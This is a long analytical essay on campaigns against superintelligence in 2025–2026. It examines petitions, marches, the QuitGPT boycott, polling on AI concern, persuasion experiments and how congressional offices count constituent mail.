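Reviews of the wider research are mildly encouraging for campaigners. Shelley Boulianne's 2015 meta-analysis of 36 studies found that more than 80% of the estimates linking social media use to civic and political participation were positive, though only about half were statistically significant. In 2020 Hedy Greijdanus and colleagues called the evidence for slacktivism mixed and concluded that online and offline action often go together. Much of this research can't establish whether online activity leads to offline action, because people who care about politics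 tend to do more of both.

So an easy first step, such as signing a petition, probably does a campaign little harm. But there is little reason to expect 100,000 signatures to lead to a march unless somebody organises one.

### Petitions as a way to find organisers

In *Recruitment by Petition* (2016), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that organisers can use a list of signatures to find out who agrees with them, which makes a petition worth circulating even if the legislature ignores it. American opponents of slavery kept collecting signatures from 1836 to 1844, when the House of Representatives had a rule that set their petitions aside without discussion.

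Carpenter and Colin Moore examined more than 8,500 of these petitions for *When Canvassers Became Activists* (2014). Women who went door to door collected at least 50% more signatures than men with the same requests in the same places. Canvassing taught the women to argue with strangers and gave them contacts across their towns, and many later used these skills and contacts in other campaigns. In a sample of activists after the Civil War, the women were four times as likely as the men to have been identifiable antislavery canvassers.

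Women who were willing to knock on doors in the 1830s were presumably unusually determined, so canvassing may not fully explain their later activism. Still, the people who carried the petition got most of the training, and an online petition needs hardly anyone to carry it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* could collect 15,000 signatures in a day without any supporter having to persuade a neighbour.

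A web form can help a campaign find organisers if it asks for more than a name and permission to send a newsletter. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the form for a march in London on 5 December 2026, let people offer to help with planning, outreach, fundraising or technology, or to run an event at their university. They could also join a bloc, such as one for students or trade unionists. These answers show organisers what each person is willing to do, which a signature alone would not, and the required postcode helps organisers put people in touch with others nearby.

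Irreplaceable used two forms for its walkout in October, one to sign the demand for a freeze on AI and another to join the walkout. This lets organisers contact the more committed group separately. They could also compare the two lists to see how many people who signed also promised to turn up.

### How many people turned up

Alistair Stewart organised PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Joseph Miller, who now directs the group, joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

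On 28 February 2026 the group helped draw a much larger crowd, joining Pull the Plug and other organisations for a march through London's King's Cross area, past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. That is an organiser's count, but *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), a Turkish news report from Anadolu Agency, also put the turnout in the "hundreds". Afterwards, the marchers could stay to discuss what responsible AI development would look like.

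Three weeks later, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports nearly 200 participants, while one of the speakers remembered about 150. The registration page of Stop The AI Race (2026) lists 189 people as having gone, but this may include some who registered and never came, and it leaves out anyone who came without registering.

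Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days of the September warnings. Campaigners demonstrated outside Downing Street on 15 September. Two days later, others gathered in San Francisco outside the software company Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). No reliable crowd estimate seems to be available for either protest.

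Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October had the widest reach. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) described rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If every site had drawn the same number, the national total would have been about 1,200. Other cities may have drawn far more people. The walkout was on a Tuesday, so many people would have had to leave work or classes to attend, and Irreplaceable had launched only in August.

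London had two more marches that autumn, both from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anadolu Agency reported hundreds of people at PauseAI's march on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the number at around 1,000 without saying who had counted. On 5 December, Pull the Plug held the March Against the Machines, which it organised with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Mills reported that hundreds joined, as did Murden (2026) in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, written for Socialist Worker, a newspaper sympathetic to the protesters.

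| Date in 2026 | Protest | Crowd estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | More than 300 | PauseAI, as organiser |
| 21 March | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Tech Newsday |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race at Dreamforce, San Francisco | None available | – |
| 20 October | Freeze AI walkout, outside OpenAI only | About two dozen | KQED |
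| 21 November | PauseAI, London | Hundreds | Anadolu Agency |
| 5 December | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Murden |

The table can't show whether the London marches grew between February and December, because "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. It does show that turnout grew far less than sign-ups. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, and all 1,000 people in the highest November estimate had signed up, then at most 5% of those who signed up marched. With 400 marchers and 40,000 sign-ups, the share would be 1%.

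Such a drop is normal. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema surveyed a Dutch community around the time of a huge peace demonstration in The Hague in 1983. About three-quarters of residents sympathised with the cause, about one in ten intended to go, and about 4% went. That is roughly one sympathiser in 19, close to the most generous figure for PauseAI. The Dutch peace movement, however, started with widespread support.

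The London crowds also had different reasons for being there. In November one protester carried a placard calling AI the stupidest way to die. On 5 December, 35 of the marchers had come by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting plans for a huge data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about water after a severe drought. People will apparently travel a long way to protest about a local problem, but it would be a stretch to count them as opponents of superintelligence.

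### Friends of friends

*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by a speaker at the San Francisco march in March, concludes that virtually everyone there knew somebody else who was going, despite the work people had put into handing out flyers, and offers this as an explanation for the small crowds. The speaker compares it to getting people to see your band at the local bar, where posters do little and most of the audience is friends and friends of friends.

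This is one person's impression, but it agrees with a well-known study of a far more dangerous campaign, the 1964 Freedom Summer drive to register Black voters in Mississippi. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam compared students who took part with others who had applied and then withdrawn. Both groups had signed up, so both presumably believed in the cause, but those who went had belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before and had stronger ties to other participants.

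If the same is true of AI, a campaign with 30,000 new names might gain more marchers by introducing them to each other than by sending them another email. This would also help explain why the September surge produced so many more sign-ups than marchers, since a post on X can reach millions of people who have never met anyone from PauseAI.

### A march that waits for 100,000 people

Some campaigners have tried to avoid small crowds by calling a march only if enough people promise to come. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website invites readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will set a date only after 100,000 people have pledged, and aim to give at least a month's notice. Marches can be powerful if they are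 large but "can send the wrong message if they're small", according to the website's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the problem behind this in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person will. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 marches alone, which is enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the next, and eventually all ten are marching.

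If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still marches, but everybody else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody follows. The crowd shrinks from ten to one even though nine of the ten people are as willing as before. A small turnout can therefore hide a good deal of support, and a turnout of two dozen outside OpenAI is a poor guide to how many others would have come to a larger rally.

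A conditional pledge gets around this because nobody has to go first. Suppose the people in the second group are each asked to promise to march if all ten make the same promise. Even the most cautious can safely agree, because they will either march with nine others or stay at home, so all ten march.

The pledge has to require the right number of people, though. Suppose the most cautious person decides never to march. If the pledge requires ten people, only nine sign and the march never happens. If it requires five, the five people with the lowest thresholds (0, 2, 2, 3 and 4) can sign, and the march goes ahead. The person with a threshold of 5 then sees that five others are going and joins, followed by those with thresholds of 6, 7 and 8, bringing the total to nine.

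At the end of May 2026, the Washington pledge had 1,056 names, about 1% of its target. Another 1,896 people had asked only for updates. September's warnings may have raised both numbers since, but the target is still daunting. It is about three-quarters of the highest signature count for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which people could sign from anywhere without promising to go to Washington.

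Some people who pledge will also stay at home. If 60% came, a march of 100,000 would need about 167,000 pledges. Organisers could set a lower target for a first march, in one city or on one campus, and use it to recruit for the next. But politicians could dismiss a small crowd, which is the risk organisers are trying to avoid. They do plan to tell supporters about smaller marches nearby, and may hold some alongside a large one in Washington.

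Stop the AI Race also wants a conditional pledge, in which the heads of AI companies promise to pause if their rivals do. The group says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would be open to this. The problem is harder for company heads than for marchers, because a company could gain a lot by promising to pause and then carrying on, whereas a marcher gains nothing by breaking a promise to come.

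### QuitGPT: a boycott as a test of commitment

Boycott organisers ask supporters to give up something they may use every day. By June 2026, QuitGPT had reported more than 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT. That figure is far higher than the count for any petition or march against superintelligence, though pledges don't measure the same thing as signatures or attendance.

The QuitGPT boycott began over a political donation, not over superintelligence. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to a committee supporting Donald Trump, according to *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), an article on the public relations trade site Everything-PR. The organisers also object to OpenAI's contracts with the US Defense Department and with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. OpenAI says that employees who make political donations speak for themselves and not for the company. *A growing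 youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes QuitGPT as youth-led and also mentions concern about the company's power and future ambitions, which is closer to the worry about superintelligence.

The figure of 700,000 comes from QuitGPT itself. Only OpenAI can see whether the people who pledged to cancel had a subscription, and whether they cancelled it. Some will have done so, others will have forgotten, and a few may have cancelled and later resubscribed.

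Even if everyone who pledged to cancel did so, OpenAI would keep nearly all of its users. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, Tech.eu reported. The 700,000 pledges come to less than 0.09% of that. Most people use ChatGPT without paying, however, so the share of subscribers would be larger. If one weekly user in 20 paid, there would be 40 million subscribers, and 700,000 cancellations would be 1.75% of them. At $20 a month each, OpenAI would lose $14 million a month, a noticeable loss but one it could probably absorb.

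There is little evidence of actual cancellations. Everything-PR reported in June that OpenAI had published no figures on cancellations in response to the campaign. QuitGPT points instead to ChatGPT's share of the generative AI market, which it says fell from 87% to 65% in a year. The boycott may have contributed, but so did new products from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity.

A product can lose market share while gaining users. If a market grows from 100 users to 200 while one product's share drops from 87% to 65%, that product's users rise from 87 to 130. Something like this seems to have happened to OpenAI, which announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. The boycott may have slowed that growth, but no public data show by how much.

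QuitGPT's organisers suggest alternatives to ChatGPT, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This makes the boycott easier to join, because people can give up ChatGPT without giving up AI. It also suits a campaign against one company's political connections. It is much less convincing as a protest against the race to superintelligence, since a person who moves a $20 subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google is still paying a company in the race. Switching would slow the race only if the new company were more willing to hold back than OpenAI, or if the fear of losing customers made all the companies more careful.

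## Whether the campaigns have changed public attitudes

Few people have marched against superintelligence, but campaigns can also influence people who would never march. Americans have grown warier of AI since 2021, and most now say they want its development to slow down. It is much less clear whether the campaigns contributed to this shift.

### Opinion, salience and beliefs about others

A campaign can change what people think, how much they care, and what they believe other people think. Salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, can stay low even when opinions are alarming. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of those voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.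 A quarter of all voters polled expected extinction but ranked at least two other issues higher, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected it. Some may have answered the extinction question without much thought, and others may think that no politician could do much about the risk.

People's beliefs about what others think matter because those who feel alone in an opinion tend to keep quiet. Suppose 64 people in 100 want a ban on superintelligence, but each of them thinks that only 30 do. A campaign that corrected this mistake might make people much more willing to speak up. An ordinary poll would miss the effect because nobody's opinion of a ban would have changed. The British public is more pro-environmental than most people think, according to Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The Future of Life Institute had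 this kind of change in mind when it said that its *Statement on Superintelligence* would create common knowledge, but pollsters rarely ask Americans how many others they think support a ban.

### What a fair test would need

If concern rises after a campaign, the campaign may have caused the rise, or people may have reacted to something else. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out in the spring of 2023, while millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Comparing polls from before and after that spring can't separate the effect of the campaigns from the effect of ChatGPT. Separating them requires a comparison group that lived through the same events but wasn't exposed to the campaigns.

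The Protect What's Human adverts started in only five states, so their effect could be estimated by comparing those states with similar ones that had no adverts. If, for example, support for regulation rose from 60% to 68% in the five states and from 60% to 66% in the others, six of the eight points would probably have happened anyway, and the adverts' effect would be about two points. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that opinion in both groups of states would otherwise have moved in parallel. The assumption is risky if the institute picked the five states because opinion there was already shifting.

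A field experiment avoids this problem by letting chance decide which places or people get the adverts. It needs a lot of people, though. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, when about half of people hold the opinion, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

For a two-point difference, d is 0.02 and n is about 9,800. A typical poll of 1,000 people would usually miss an effect of that size. If researchers randomly assign whole towns instead of individuals, they need even more people, because neighbours tend to think alike. They should also interview the same people again months later, since an effect that fades in a week is of little use to a campaign. No group campaigning against superintelligence seems to have published a test like this.

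### What the repeated polls show

Without such tests, the best available evidence comes from pollsters who have asked the same question for years. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the concerned share jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. The first campaigns may have contributed to the jump, but the three years of campaigning that followed did not raise the share further.

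Although the total stayed flat, the concerned share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good dipped and then recovered. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose sharply between April 2025 and March 2026. That period included the *Statement on Superintelligence* and the launch of Protect What's Human. But the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose even more, from 56% to 70%, so worry about work may explain much of the change.

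Only one of these series concerns extinction. In April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and 37% in March 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). YouGov recorded a rise later that year. Concern about extinction therefore fell in the two years after the most famous warnings about it. It might have fallen further without them, but these figures give little sign that the campaigns were steadily winning people over.

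| Source | Answer counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, for Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
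| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 37% (March 2025) |

The YouGov figures are a little less reliable than the others because YouGov draws its samples from an online panel that anyone can join. Roser (2026) left out all polls of this type in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Still, a pollster that uses the same method each time can give a fair idea of a trend, even if its percentages are too high or too low.

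The September 2026 warnings brought the movement its largest burst of attention. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks later, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in day-to-day life, slightly below the March figure. The warnings may have changed few minds, but someone newly afraid of superintelligence could sensibly answer that AI was still useful at work. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. There seem to be no earlier results for that question, so the figure can't show whether the warnings raised concern.

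### How much people care

Many people have long been concerned about AI without making it a priority. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, although YouGov's polls that year found more than 40% concerned that AI could end the human race. Two years later, Trippenbach and colleagues drew on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a lower concern than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

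The September warnings did not put AI at the top of voters' concerns. Seven weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, voters' main priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). A survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC also put living costs well ahead of AI (*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, EconoTimes, 2026). AI may still have risen from a very low position, which these rankings would not show.

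Trippenbach and colleagues also examined online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's 2023 international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press began to report widely on suicides linked to chatbots. They found little strong evidence that warnings from well-known figures increased public interest in regulation.

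That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on a measure that can miss small effects. Published search figures are usually scaled so that the busiest week equals 100. If the suicide stories prompted 50,000 searches in that week and the pause letter prompted 1,000 in another, the letter's week would appear as a 2. People can also read about a letter on the front page without searching for anything. The comparison is still uncomfortable for campaigners, because news of a family's loss apparently led more people to search for information about regulation than years of expert warnings had.

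### The poll behind the 64% figure

Campaigners often say that 64% of Americans oppose building superintelligence now. The figure comes from a survey of 2,000 adults that the firm Bryson Gillette carried out for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It combines two answers. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Combining them is fair because both groups would object to building it today, but almost half of the 64% want something stricter than the institute's own petition.

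Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the short explanation that respondents received before they answered. The explanation defines superhuman AI, names Meta and OpenAI as companies that intend to build it, and says that many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI rapidly, potentially within months or even weeks. It also mentions "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents rated lists of benefits and risks as well. Two-thirds thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and almost exactly as many thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to.

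Briefing respondents first is defensible, since many had presumably never considered the question and the briefing gave both sides. But it means the 64% reflects what Americans say after a briefing, so it is poor evidence that any campaign had already persuaded them.

The institute's publicity also exaggerated the results. Its summary says respondents wanted to wait for "scientific agreement" on safety, a phrase that matches the petition. Bryson Gillette described the answer as requiring confirmation of safety, with no mention of agreement among scientists. The press release exaggerated further. In it, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin reported. That figure included everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". About a third of that 95% had chosen neither of the cautious answers,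 and some of them were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

Some respondents may have agreed with whatever the pollster proposed. Among people who knew least about AI, an immediate pause was one of the three most popular approaches, yet 39% of the same group supported unrestricted development.

### Pairs of statements

In the institute's March 2026 poll, 1,004 likely voters had to choose between opposing statements. They preferred one bundle of policies to another by 80% to 10%. The less popular bundle let markets "decide what works", and respondents could not choose a mixture, such as strict rules for the most powerful systems and light ones for everything else.

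The result on superintelligence came from a different kind of question, in which people rated a single statement that governments should prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute reported that 69% agreed and 9% disagreed, which leaves 22% who did neither. To disagree, a respondent had to reject a ban that would last only as long as scientists and the public had doubts. Support would probably be lower if a pollster asked whether the government should stop American companies from building the world's most capable AI, although the policy might be the same.

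The sample was also less informative than its size suggests. A simple random sample of 1,004 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, but the institute gave 4.7, the margin for a simple random sample of about 435. The margin is presumably larger because the pollster gave some people's answers more weight than others' to match the electorate and to allow for failed attention checks. This hardly matters for a lead of 60 points, but it matters more for comparisons between smaller groups, such as the 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's who chose the winning bundle.

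### What independent polls find

Independent pollsters also find that Americans prefer caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The institute's 80% was therefore not a one-off result, since Fox got the same figure even though its question included one of the best arguments for speed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

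Support for stopping is much weaker when people can choose to slow down instead. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded that month that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. These polls don't refute the 64%, because "powerful AI systems" covers far more than superintelligence. Someone could consistently want to slow AI in general and ban superintelligence in particular.

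A middle answer makes an even bigger difference, as three of the polls in Roser's comparison show. The table uses Quinnipiac's newer figures.

| Poll | Negative | Both equally | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

Pessimists outnumber optimists by almost six to one in Pew's figures and by about three to two in Quinnipiac's. Many people who would say "both equally" evidently lean towards optimism when they have to choose. A campaign or a company can therefore find a respectable poll to suit its story, which is a good reason to compare results only when the question is the same. Roser's broader finding holds despite the changes in wording, as all five polls in the comparison had more negative answers than positive ones.

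Questions about extinction vary just as widely. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to accept than the claim that AI will end the human race. In Jain's poll, 27% said extinction was likely. People may even be expressing general unease about technology. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

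### An hour at Harvard

More direct evidence comes from a roughly hour-long talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised the case that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's anonymous answers to the same questions at the start and the end.

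About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

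Altogether, 29 people moved up and six moved down. Kestin and Soares tested whether this could be luck by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, each person who changed had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up. Under the other, up and down were equally likely. The first makes the result far more probable:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the change, but social pressure could still explain it. There was no control group, and the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker whose views everyone knew. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

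The audience was also unusual, with an average starting estimate of 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. Since 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, we can learn little from the rise to 96%. The finding about newcomers is the most useful for campaigners, because most of the public is more like the newcomers than like the rest of the audience.

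### An experiment in three countries

Unlike the Harvard study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, had a control group. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned each person to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy, or no statement. None of the statements was about superintelligence.

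Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one raised it by 4, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The statements did not make people more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues asked people whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, and 45% of those who had read no statement said yes. The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on this share, and the other two reduced it by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign, but about 3% then did so on the website, or one in 14 of those who had said yes. The link came at the end of a long survey, which must have put some people off. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the statements' effect on actual signing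 is unknown.

About two months later, they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and Germany's government had collapsed, so people had other things to think about. One exposure wasn't enough to have a lasting effect, but a real campaign repeats its message and may do better.

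In the follow-up, participants, even those who had chosen the optimistic petition, expected the pessimistic and balanced petitions to attract far more signatures than the optimistic one. People who are wary of AI's effect on jobs may therefore already think that many others agree with them, in which case a campaign has less to gain from telling them so. It is unclear whether the same is true of a ban on superintelligence.

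### A partisan gap opens

Battiston and colleagues studied why AI had not become a polarising issue. In their experiment, the statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The pessimistic statement, for example, raised concern about job losses most among people who had started out optimistic. The researchers argue that politicians had little reason to campaign on AI because parties look for issues that divide voters.

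American opinion has since begun to split along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Pew's June figures show a smaller gap, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI.

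This is bad news for groups that have tried hard to recruit from both parties. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer in 2025 that the movement must avoid the polarisation of climate change "at all costs". President Trump's support for the AI industry may explain the gap better than anything campaigners did, but nobody seems to have tested this. Concern among conservatives had barely changed since 2023, so there is little sign that the campaigns drove them away.

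### What protests do to opinion

Protests seldom change national opinion much. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), the economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on issues including guns, immigration and the environment. They tracked opinion before and after each movement began and compared areas with more and fewer protests. The protests set off a lot of online activity, but for 13 of the 14 movements the effects on opinion and voting were close to zero. The Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 were the exception, and shifted views on racial discrimination. Millions of people joined those protests, whereas marches against AI have drawn hundreds.

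Disruptive protests can get far more coverage than you would expect from their numbers. In the British study led by Vandeweerdt, researchers took 100 news articles about disruptive environmental protests from the two years to October 2025. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who read none.

About 13% of the comparison group named the environment as one of the country's main problems, and the share was 13 percentage points higher among people who read the article. (The report gives the increase as "13%", but a 13% relative increase would be less than 2 points, which the sample was too small to detect.) Support for three environmental policies rose by 3 points from 47%. The share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54%, possibly because readers didn't want to be associated with the protesters. The results are preliminary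 and measure only the immediate effect of reading one article. They suggest that disruption draws attention to an issue more easily than it changes opinions about it, and AI campaigners lack attention more than they lack agreement.

### Radical and moderate groups

A radical group's actions, such as disruption, can also raise or lower support for more moderate groups in the same movement. This is called the radical flank effect. The radicals may make the moderates look reasonable, or they may discredit the whole cause.

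Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported in 2022 that people supported a moderate group more when its movement also had a radical one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. The effect came from radical tactics, not radical demands. But earlier work by Feinberg and others had found that extreme protests can put people off a movement altogether.

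Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, studied outside the laboratory whether radical protest raises support for moderate groups. It surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to warm to Friends of the Earth the most.

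Support for climate policies also rose, but apparently not because of the blockade. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew were no more likely to support such policies, and the link was, if anything, slightly negative. The researchers attributed the rise to news coverage of COP27, a concurrent United Nations climate summit. The summit could also have influenced the Friends of the Earth result, since people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both the blockade and the summit. A comparison group is needed to separate a protest's effect from that of other events.

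The closest parallel among AI groups would be Stop AI's blockades making the Future of Life Institute or PauseAI look moderate. Simpson and colleagues' results imply that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not have this effect by itself, but its tactics might. However, people can't compare groups they haven't heard of. By the end of the motorway protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was already a familiar name. If people who know neither Stop AI nor PauseAI notice only that "AI protesters" have blocked a door, they may blame all the groups.

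### The threat at OpenAI's offices

That danger became more serious in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist purportedly made a threat. According to Transformer, the person was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both released statements condemning all violence.

PauseAI commented on an incident attributed to another group, which suggests that it expected the public to confuse the two. A threat of violence is also very different from a blocked motorway. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radical action can help everyone by raising a subject's profile, but that violence "can bring the whole movement down" because people come to see all of it as tarnished. Two months earlier, the writer Anton Leicht had warned that a popular movement would put reasonable AI safety organisations at risk of being associated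 with protesters whom others regard as cranks.

No poll seems to have measured the incident's effect on public opinion of either group. The effect may have been small, since few people would have heard of the groups. They can expect closer scrutiny of any future threat, because in September 2026 they gained tens of thousands of supporters, most of whom their organisers have never met.

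## What research shows about petitions and pressure on lawmakers

Public opinion can lead to a ban on superintelligence only if lawmakers learn what the public wants and act on it. In the US Congress, much of what members know about voters' wishes comes from the aides who handle the mail.

### From the inbox to the vote

For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior aides in August 2016 and later interviewed 18 of them about how their offices deal with messages from voters. An office generally logs every call, email, letter and fax in a database. Staff then sort the messages by issue and count how many people want the member to vote for or against a bill. The count often goes into the aide's recommendation on how to vote. At weekly meetings, staff also tell the member which issues they have heard about most.

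A constituent contact is a call, email, letter or visit to a legislator from someone that legislator represents. Signing the *Statement on Superintelligence* isn't one, because the petition isn't addressed to any legislator. Even messages that reach a legislator may be hard to count. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether such messages are worth the effort, noted that ControlAI's prewritten letter raised concern about extinction without naming a bill. An aide can file that letter under AI but can't count it for or against any bill. The small Resistbot petition for Senator Sanders's bill avoids this problem.

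The same essay reports that a member of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and may now get about 3,000. If a campaign persuaded 10,000 people across the country to write to their representatives in one week, each of the 435 House offices would get about 23 letters on average, less than 1% of 3,000.

### Form letters and personal ones

Most campaigns offer supporters a prewritten message because few people will write their own. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, senior staff ranked visits as most influential, followed by personal messages, lobbyists, and form messages. Most said form messages had some influence. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88% of staff said personal emails influenced their boss, though only 19% of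 those said the emails had a lot of influence. These figures are probably too high, because aides have a reason to tell pollsters that they listen to voters.

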